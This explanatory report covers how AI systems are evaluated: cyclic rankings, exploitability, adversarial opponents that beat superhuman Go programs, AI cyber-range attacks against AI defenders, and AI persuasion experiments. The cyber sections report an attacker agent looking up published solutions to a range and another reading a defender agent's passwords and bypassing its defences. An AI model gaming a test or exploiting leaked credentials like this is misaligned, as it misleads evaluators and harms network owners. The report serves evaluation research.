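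Real programs can also beat one another in a cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) examined results for two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program called Zen. The first version beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Giving each program two extra numbers to represent such cycles corrected both mistakes.

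The choice of opponents can also change a score directly. Suppose that A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each player wins half its games. Now someone enters a copy of C, which draws with the original, and a draw counts as half a win:

| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
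| C | 1 | 0 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copy of C | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | – | 1/2 |

B now looks twice as good as A, though no player has changed. Elo ratings have the same problem. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. In this pool, B ends up about 183 points above A, which implies a 74% chance of beating A, even though B has never done so. With nine identical Cs instead of two, A's average would fall to 10% and B's would rise to 90%. A developer could accidentally cause this by entering several similar versions of one model in a tournament.

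### Correcting for copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a correction called Nash averaging, which weights each opponent by treating the table of results as a second game. In this game, two managers each secretly pick a player to send into a match. A manager who always sent A would lose to one who sent C, so each manager does best to pick at random with suitable probabilities. They are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only their own probabilities. A player's Nash average is its score against the equilibrium mix of players. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

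With three players, the equilibrium gives each of them a weight of 1/3. After the copy enters, A and B keep their weights, while C and its copy get 1/6 each. A's score, including an even match against itself, is then

1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0 = 1/2

B and C also score 1/2, as they did before the copy was added. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of win rates. This logarithm is infinite for a certain win, so the winners in their version of this example win 99% of the time. The weights are the same in both versions.

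Whether an evaluator should remove copies depends on the purpose of the test. If two thirds of the suppliers that an agent will meet use the same negotiating software, that software should make up two thirds of the test, because the population value depends on how common each opponent is. Nash averaging would discard this information. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user and needs a varied set of players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that Nash averaging may judge agents on only a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. The weights can also change abruptly, as in one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, where a tiny improvement in one player's results raises its weight from one half to one.

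Researchers now have other ways to handle cycles. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) compared game-playing programs across more than 400 environments. They used AlphaRank and Soft Condorcet Optimization instead of Elo, partly to avoid assuming that skill is transitive.

### When the winner depends on the context

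A single ranking can still mislead someone whose needs differ from the average user's. One AI assistant may be best for programmers and another for translators. Even within one group, there may be no overall favourite. Suppose three users rank three assistants from best to worst as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Each user's ranking is consistent, but two users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

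Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, address both problems by computing a separate equilibrium for each context. Their payoff for agent j against agent k in context x is

A_jk(x) = P(j preferred to k, given x) − P(k preferred to j, given x)

The context might be a prompt, a language or a group of users. Agents with positive probability in the equilibrium count as winners for that context, so the method can report several winners when preferences form a cycle. The method can also penalize agents that cost more to run.

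Most people compare only a few agents, so a statistical model has to estimate how the missing comparisons would have turned out, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the equilibrium. The new method, NashEval, corrects the estimates using the votes people cast, with extra weight for comparisons that the system rarely showed. It then learns one function that maps each context to its equilibrium, which avoids solving a new game every time. Ma and colleagues prove that, with this method, errors in the estimates have only a higher-order effect on the quality of the equilibrium. Roughly, errors of 10% would have an effect on the scale of 1%.

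In experiments on simulated and real data, NashEval consistently identified the best-performing agents across contexts. It requires every relevant comparison to have some chance of appearing in the records, so it can't evaluate agents for a kind of user nobody has surveyed. It also describes only preferences that people have already expressed, so a different measure is needed for opponents who study an agent and then change tactics.

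### Best responses and exploitability

The best response to a player is the strategy that earns an opponent the most, given how that player behaves. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let v(π, ρ) be a player's average payoff when it follows strategy π and its opponent follows ρ. Then

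b(π) = the ρ that makes v(π, ρ) as small as possible

exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here b(π) is the best response and v* is the value of the game, the average payoff that perfect play guarantees. If the game has different roles, such as moving first or second, researchers average exploitability over them.

For example, suppose someone plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time, which wins 50% of the games and loses 25%. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth -1, the opponent gains an average of 0.25 points per game. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who chose all three equally often would break even on average, so their match results would not reveal the weakness.

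Exploitability is closely related to the guaranteed value. A player with exploitability 0.25 in a game worth 0 is guaranteed to average at least −0.25 against any opponent. The system may have another plan that guarantees more, so showing that one plan is exploitable doesn't establish the system's guaranteed value.

In small games, a computer can find the opponent's best response exactly by holding the player's strategy fixed and working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decisions, it considers what the opponent can't see, such as the player's hidden card, and weights each possibility by how likely it is given the player's strategy. It then picks the action with the highest average payoff. Timbers and colleagues report that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker.

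They also used Leduc poker to show how misleading match results can be. A nearly perfect player beat a trained agent by an average of 0.72 points per game, but a best response would have won about 2.39. The trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that chose its actions at random.

An exact solution also lets researchers check individual decisions. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three small language models on five games for which they had nearly perfect strategies, with an exploitability of at most 0.013% of the largest payoff. They looked at 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the nearly perfect strategy changed its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the language model's action never changed. A win rate can hide this flaw because, as Kingston and colleagues point out, a poor decision still wins some of the time.

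Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as games grow. It is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^160, and Go has about 10^170.

### Training an opponent

For larger games, researchers can train an opponent to find a player's weaknesses. They freeze the player, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem, and let a second program practise against it. In two small games where the exact answer was known, Timbers and colleagues found that neural networks trained this way achieved 86% to 97% of the best response's gains.

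In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) used the approach to test Solly, an AI agent that plays Liar's Poker. Each player holds hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. The next player must bid higher or challenge the last bid. Solly learned by playing billions of hands against itself. The table shows its results in a reduced two-player version, in which each hand has three digits from 1 to 3. Solly won or lost $1 per hand, and the last column includes the standard error.

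| Opponent | Hands | Hands won by Solly | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | $19 ± $3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | $9 ± $3 |
| Elite human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 ± $10 |
| Opponent trained against Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 ± $3 |

The human players were veterans of Wall Street, where the game was popular in the 1980s, and some had played for thousands of dollars. Their small lead over Solly could easily be luck, but the trained opponent's lead is much too large for that. This opponent was a small neural network that practised against a frozen copy of Solly for a million steps.

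Solly's exploitability in this game is therefore at least about $12 per 100 hands. Dewey and colleagues describe such estimates as lower bounds, because a better opponent might find weaknesses that theirs missed. They tried a network with layers four times as large, and it did no better. This is some evidence that the bound is close to the true exploitability, though a different training method might still have found more weaknesses.

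A lower bound on a strategy's exploitability gives an upper bound on the outcome the strategy guarantees. Testing against a weak opponent can leave that upper bound too high, which makes the system look more dependable than it is. This should worry a company that is about to let an agent negotiate on its behalf.

Training an opponent to beat a player can fail for reasons that have little to do with the player's strength. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents against successive versions of their own chess program. The opponents beat an early version but none of the later ones. The researchers suspect that the opponents never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Different methods also find different weaknesses. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, their method found 69% of the possible gains against a player that always calls, while an older method found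 99%. Against a player that acts at random, their method found 99% and the older one 65%. An evaluator should probably try several methods and report the largest gain.

Exploitability can also give very different players the same score. A chess program that loses to one obscure sequence of moves is as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, because a best response always beats both. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. That number would help someone choose a response set, since a casual opponent won't search for weeks to find the obscure sequence but a determined one might.

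With three or more players, even perfect equilibrium play doesn't guarantee a player's result, because the others can together do damage that none of them could do alone. Dewey and colleagues saw a mild form of this when Solly played against two copies of o3. One copy won 15 points per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Both copies bid so predictably that one could infer the other's hand, although they hadn't agreed to cooperate.

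### Giving a model a random number

Predictable play is costly in many games, so a strong player has to randomise. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models can do this in a version of matching pennies. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom while the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. The table gives Row's prize and then Column's, as multiples of a base prize:

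| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Foster set k to 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top half the time, Column averages 1.5 with either choice and has nothing to exploit, whatever the value of k, because k doesn't affect Column's prizes. If Column plays Left with probability 1/k, Row averages 2 − 1/k with either choice. In equilibrium, Row should therefore ignore the size of its own large prize, and Column should play Left less often as that prize grows.

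When k was 8 and they had no tool, the six models chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% of human subjects who chose Top in an earlier experiment. A Column player who expects Top can play Right and earn 2 instead of 1.5, a gain of 33%, which reduces Row's average from 1.875 to 1.

The models often failed to randomize correctly even when they had the right probabilities. Every reply in a sample from Gemma 4 correctly calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then gave a reason for choosing a single action. Foster also ran a simpler task with no opponent, in which the prompt specified how likely each option should be. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier option every time.

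Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, with no advice on how to use it. To measure exploitability, he split the replies to each prompt in half, used one half to choose the opponent's best action, and measured that action's payoff against the other half. This stops an opponent from getting credit for fitting chance patterns. The table shows how much the opponent gained over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all three values of k. The last column shows how often each model used the tool when k was 4 or 8.

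| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 62% |

Every model became harder to exploit. An opponent's remaining gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the samples were too small to rule out gains of more than 10% for an opponent with perfect knowledge of their habits.

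The other models remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma 4 used the tool in nearly every decision when k was 2 but rarely when the large prize was bigger. Nemotron used it almost every time but often chose the wrong probabilities. As Column, it played Left in about a third of its replies, when the equilibrium probability was 25% or 12.5%. In the task without an opponent, all six models followed the stated probabilities closely once they had the tool, so telling a model which probabilities to use would probably remove most of the remaining weakness, at least in games where someone can calculate them.

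Adding the tool changes how the model's capability is elicited, and the measured benefit depends on the opponent. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium probabilities, both of the model's actions earn the same on average, so the tool can't improve its score. As with the bicycle agent's bluffing scaffold, an evaluator who tested only against such an opponent could choose the wrong setup, here by leaving out a tool that protects the model from opponents who exploit predictable play.

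None of the six models is its developer's strongest, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The opponent had also seen between 5 and 20 replies to exactly the same prompt, an advantage that a stranger in a single game would lack. That advantage may be realistic when thousands of people use the same model. Foster points out that an opponent could learn the model's habits from one user's agent and then exploit them against another's.

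### Superhuman Go programs that lost

A Go program can be superhuman and still be exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to defeat KataGo, then one of the strongest Go programs in the world. These opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders, though they didn't play Go well in the usual sense. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win consistently without a computer's help.

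KataGo was superhuman against ordinary opponents, but once the response set includes the trained opponents, the win rate that KataGo's way of playing guarantees is below 3%. No number of extra games against ordinary opponents would have revealed this, and neither would a rating. If a trained opponent beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, the three form a cycle like A, B and C, and a few losses to one unusual player would barely lower KataGo's rating in a large pool.

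Evaluators should check how such an opponent wins before drawing conclusions. Timbers and colleagues had earlier trained an opponent that beat their own Go program by exploiting how the software scored finished games. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the program the win. That failure came largely from how wins were counted, whereas KataGo's losses came from blunders that human experts could also provoke. When Timbers and colleagues gave their program more time to search, the opponent took longer to find the weakness but still found it.

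KataGo's weakness proved hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that it persisted in versions of the program trained to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, alternating repeatedly between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and changing the design of the neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new opponents trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original.

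A defence can therefore look successful because the test reuses old opponents. To estimate what result a defended system can guarantee, an evaluator has to train new opponents against the final version, and do so again whenever the system changes. Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable setting for a robust defence because the programs are so strong on average and the game is so narrow. An agent that bargains in ordinary language faces far more possible tactics, so a good record against typical customers is weak evidence of how it would fare against someone who had practised on a copy of it.

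## How do cyberattack results change when the network is defended?

A company's security team can notice an attack and respond to it. Most tests of AI hacking include no such team. They use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or AI agents can carry out attacks without harming anyone. The agent starts with limited access and tries to reach a goal, such as administrator control of certain machines.

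Evaluators can count the steps an agent completes along a planned route, the flags it collects (hidden pieces of text that prove it got in) or the hosts it takes over (computers on the network). They can also record only whether it reached the final goal. These scores can give different impressions of the same run. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps (69%), but those steps would have taken a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack (43%).

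### The Last Ones: nobody is watching

That 32-step range is The Last Ones, the simulated company network mentioned earlier, and its steps run from first exploration to full takeover. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released eighteen months later, averaged 9.8. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it averaged 22 steps with up to 100 million tokens, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

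AISI reports that a later checkpoint (a newer version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos is weak evidence of improvement. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The results on Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence. The later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never did.

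The Last Ones test favoured the attacker. It started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but that the test couldn't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy: strong locks, no guards

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier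 ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route built in, so the agents had to find weaknesses that the designers hadn't put there.

Each agent received one goal, administrator control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
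|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate on this range above 78% with 95% confidence, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05. This small sample is therefore enough to rule out luck as the main explanation.

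A network misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, which makes it less clear what the models succeeded at. They had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders who already had a foothold. The test measures how well a model can move through a network from the inside and provides much less evidence about whether it can break in. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

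Zero Energy had security software that reacted automatically on individual machines, but it had no security team and no human or AI agent responding to incidents. The designers also had to turn off one Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other conditions made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in than most companies' networks.

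The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but the resulting success rate doesn't show what an ordinary user of the public version could do. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Thesis9 quotes the institute as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of elicitation, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could all help, perhaps on networks harder than this one. But the result is not a floor for defended networks, because the same model with the same elicitation could do worse once defenders respond.

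Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to expect worse results on a defended network. On tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion (getting past defences unnoticed), almost the same as Sol's 51%. A model can succeed on an undefended range with network attack skills alone.

### Adding an AI defender

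*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on the same networks with and without an AI agent defending them. It reports that attackers captured 41–100% of the flags or hosts on static networks, and 0–55% once defenders were present.

The undefended tests covered three platforms. On two commercial training labs, the best valid results were 5 of 5 flags and 14 of 27. One run on the second lab reached 19 flags, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accepted only 14 after discovering that the agent had looked up published solutions. On MHBench, an open-source platform, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks, which is the 41% in the headline. It captured every flag on four of the networks but only 8 of 25 on another. The third platform, CYBER RANGES, provides exercises for military, government and business clients, and the attacker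 eventually took over both scenarios there.

Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended test. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own hardware. On two of the MHBench networks, the researchers tried a defender on one host, a separate defender on every host, and a single defender controlling all the hosts. The table shows how many flags or hosts the attacker captured.

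| Network | Defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall (6 flags) | On one host | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| | On every host | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| | One in control of all | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| EnterpriseA (30 flags) | On one host, three placements | 20 | 18, 20, 21 | 18, 20, 20 |
| | On every host | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | One in control of all | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Scenario A, a company (13 hosts) | Team of agents | 11 | 6 | 11 |
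| Scenario B, two organisations (15 hosts) | Team of agents | All | 0 | 0 |

The table contains 20 defended results. Ten are zero, nine are between 60% and 85% of the available targets, and one, the 6 of 13 hosts in Scenario A, falls in between. The headline range of 0–55% therefore leaves out almost half of the results. The 55% appears to be those 6 hosts as a share of the 11 the attacker took when nobody was defending. A better summary is that a defender covering the whole network usually stopped the attacker, while a defender on one host made little difference.

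### How much did the defenders really help?

The study reports only one result for each defended combination, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that agents this variable need statistical evaluation. *AgentCyberRange (2026)*, a separate open benchmark, also found that results varied widely from run to run. In two undefended sessions of Scenario A, the attacker took 6 hosts in one and 11 in the other, though crashed workstations held it back in the first. The drop from 11 hosts to 6 with Opus defending is no larger than the difference between those two sessions. The longer time is more persuasive evidence of the defender's effect, since the attacker needed 12 hours 9 minutes against Opus, compared with 4 hours 11 minutes in the better undefended session.

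The result in Scenario B depends partly on how long the attacker had. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over everything. The defended sessions ended after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In an undefended session of 4 hours 10 minutes, the attacker took over only 3 hosts, so the fairer comparison for a short session is 3 hosts without a defender and 0 with one.

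In Scenario B, the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The Alias2-mini defender watched the wrong part of the network and put its blocking rules on its own machine. The attacker still captured nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and other protections. That result is more like a failed attack on an undefended network than a successful defence.

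The defenders' advantages were partly realistic. Like a real security team, they had a full map of the network and administrator access. On CYBER RANGES, they also started 30 minutes before the attacker. Companies rarely get that much warning, although one that has spent months securing its network may be better prepared than these agents were.

On MHBench, the defenders that prevented every capture did so by making every server unreachable. The score counted captured flags but didn't measure whether the servers could still do their work. *Certifying Ghosts (2026)* describes 23 contests between AI attackers and defenders in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities while the attackers gained entry to 28.3%. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion.

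Several of the study's authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells alias2-mini, a defender they tested, as part of its *CSI Cybersecurity Superintelligence* product. Others work for the company behind CYBER RANGES, which benefits if customers want ranges with active defenders. The study's tables do include alias2-mini's failure in Scenario A, where it locked itself out after four hours and the attacker took as many hosts as it had without a defender. Given these interests, the tables deserve more weight than the abstract, which emphasises that alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did.

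### Which value does each range measure?

On an undefended range, the response r in S(m, e, r) is that nobody reacts. This usually helps an attacker more than anything else a security team could do, so the result approximates the best-case value for that network. The same is true of Zero Energy. Its stronger protections make the network harder to attack, but they were in place before the attack and nobody adjusted them during it.

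The approximation isn't exact, because an attacker could occasionally do slightly better against an incompetent defender than against an undefended network. In Scenario A, the Opus defender changed passwords across the network but didn't secure the monitoring system, and the attacker found a new password in that system's records.

A range with one defender measures the attacker's value against that defender. The difference between Opus and alias2-mini in Scenario A shows how little of that result can carry over to another defender. Human defenders also differ. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a US government exercise in which official testers acted as attackers and got into two organisations. The water facility quickly detected and blocked them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. Estimating an attacker's value against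 a population of defenders would require results from many such teams.

None of these ranges gives a guaranteed value, because none tests every defence in the response set. If the set includes switching off every server, that value is zero for every attacker, as it was for the café's agent once a supplier could refuse everyone. A useful response set would contain only defences that keep essential services running. Even then, failure against one strong defender would limit only the guaranteed value of that way of attacking. A quieter or more patient attack by the same model might do better.

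Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will remain difficult as models improve, because attackers and defenders will both benefit from better models. That would also make the scores harder to interpret, because a score could stay at 30% for years while both sides become far more capable. An evaluator could measure the attacker's progress separately by testing each new attacker against last year's defender as well as the latest one. The study tested only one attacking model against defenders, so it can't show whether the improvements would cancel out.

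### Could the attackers adapt?

The attackers could adapt during a session. In Scenario B, the attacker spent about six hours trying and failing to get around the Opus defender's blocks. In Scenario A, it got back in after the defender changed the passwords. But the attacker had never practised against either defender, and the researchers didn't train one to exploit a frozen copy of a defender, the way researchers did with KataGo. The zeros in the table therefore come from attackers facing a defence for the first time.

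An accident during the study suggests that preparation might help an attacker a lot. The attacker and defender shared a management computer, where the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords, and then bypassed the defences entirely. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues moved the agents to separate machines, which was sensible for a controlled comparison. A real attacker wouldn't normally get the passwords so easily, but it could buy a copy of a commercial defence agent and study it.

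The attackers may also have been easier to catch than future ones. Although told to be stealthy, they set off thousands of alerts, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the study probably overestimates how well defenders detect intruders. Other evidence from the first half of 2026 is similar. *Sovereign by necessity? (2026)* cites the NCSC's view in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, and *AgentCyberRange* found that agents left warning signs when defences put them under pressure.

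This noise could reflect weak elicitation as much as a lack of ability. An evaluator who develops a scaffold on an undefended range has no reason to reward stealth, and may well choose one that is fast but noisy. Testing that scaffold against a defender would then understate the model's ability, for the same reason that the bluffing scaffold did badly with suspicious bicycle sellers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in cyber evaluations. To estimate a ceiling, the evaluator should also tune the attacker against those defenders before the final test.

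### Release decisions and defence plans

A developer deciding whether to release a model should give considerable weight to the undefended result, because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds against 90% of unmonitored networks and 5% of monitored ones, and one network in ten is unmonitored. Its average success rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 5% = 13.5%. But an attacker who can tell which networks are unmonitored can target only those and succeed 90% of the time, and the developer cannot make their owners hire security teams before the release.

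Under one part of OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber threshold if it can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't require anyone to be defending the target during the attack, so Zero Energy is relevant evidence. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

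One drawback of relying on undefended tests is that a developer might withhold a model that poses little danger to well-run organisations and could help them find their own weaknesses. But a developer can release a model to some users without releasing it to everyone. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users and monitors how they use it. Results from tests on defended networks would help a developer decide how widely to extend such access.

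A hospital planning its defences knows its own network and can decide how to protect it, but it has to commit to a defence before an attacker looks for the best way through. If the hospital picks the best defence available, the relevant figure is the attacker's second-mover value. A single session against an unfamiliar defender can make the hospital look safer than it is, so the test should give the attacker many attempts and let it learn from each one.

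Times from an undefended range can still help the hospital set a target for its security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes. If the model had behaved the same way with a security team present, a team that always contained intruders within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs, while one that took 15.4 hours would have stopped only about half. Five hours is an optimistic limit, because the model had no reason to hurry or hide on an undefended range.

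## How is a ceiling measured when success is another person's decision?

A voter, donor or buyer can stop a persuader just by saying no, whereas a security team has to catch an intruder to stop it. The guaranteed value of persuasion is therefore zero, and persuasion researchers nearly always report an average over many people. That average estimates the population value from below. It depends on the model and instructions the researchers choose, and on how the people who sign up respond.

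### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose a model argues for a tax on sugary drinks. Participants rate their agreement from 0 to 100, talk to the model and rate it again, and the average rises from 42 to 58. Some of those 16 points may have nothing to do with the model, because people often answer differently the second time and some want to please the researchers. Researchers therefore assign people at random to either the persuasive conversation or a control conversation about something unrelated. If the control group ends at 44 in this invented example, then

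effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group = 58 − 44 = 14 points

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so other influences on the ratings should largely cancel out.

People can give a high rating without acting on it, so some experiments also measure what people do, such as signing a petition or giving away money. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between a conversation's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. In one of its experiments, telling the model to provide plenty of information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst way to change behaviour. The best prompt for changing opinions may therefore be a poor one for raising donations.

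### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI models and skilled, well-paid people persuade others. Their four preregistered experiments (ones with a public plan written in advance) included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten British policy issues. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI model.

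The human persuaders included randomly chosen laypeople, laypeople selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and canvassers from a fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the models shifted attitudes by an average of 13.9 points compared with the control group. They beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points. In the third, the canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and the models shifted them by 5.9 points more. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed the model's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

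In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that Claude's advantage extends beyond ratings, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than changing a vote or setting up a monthly payment.

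When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. A claim about the most a persuader can achieve therefore needs to include when the effect was measured. The 12.9 points may matter for swaying a vote tomorrow, but the 1.9 is more relevant to changing public opinion permanently.

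### Slowing the AI down

The models wrote much longer messages than people did, and almost instantly. To find out how much this mattered, the second experiment included a version of the AI that had to write and reply at roughly the debaters' pace. Debaters in that experiment also had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

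| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

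Models don't reliably follow instructions about length, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 by the halfway point, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words.

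The tie suggests that the AI's advantage comes mainly from how much it can write in the time available. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. The groups differed in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't prove that adding claims to a conversation would make it more persuasive.

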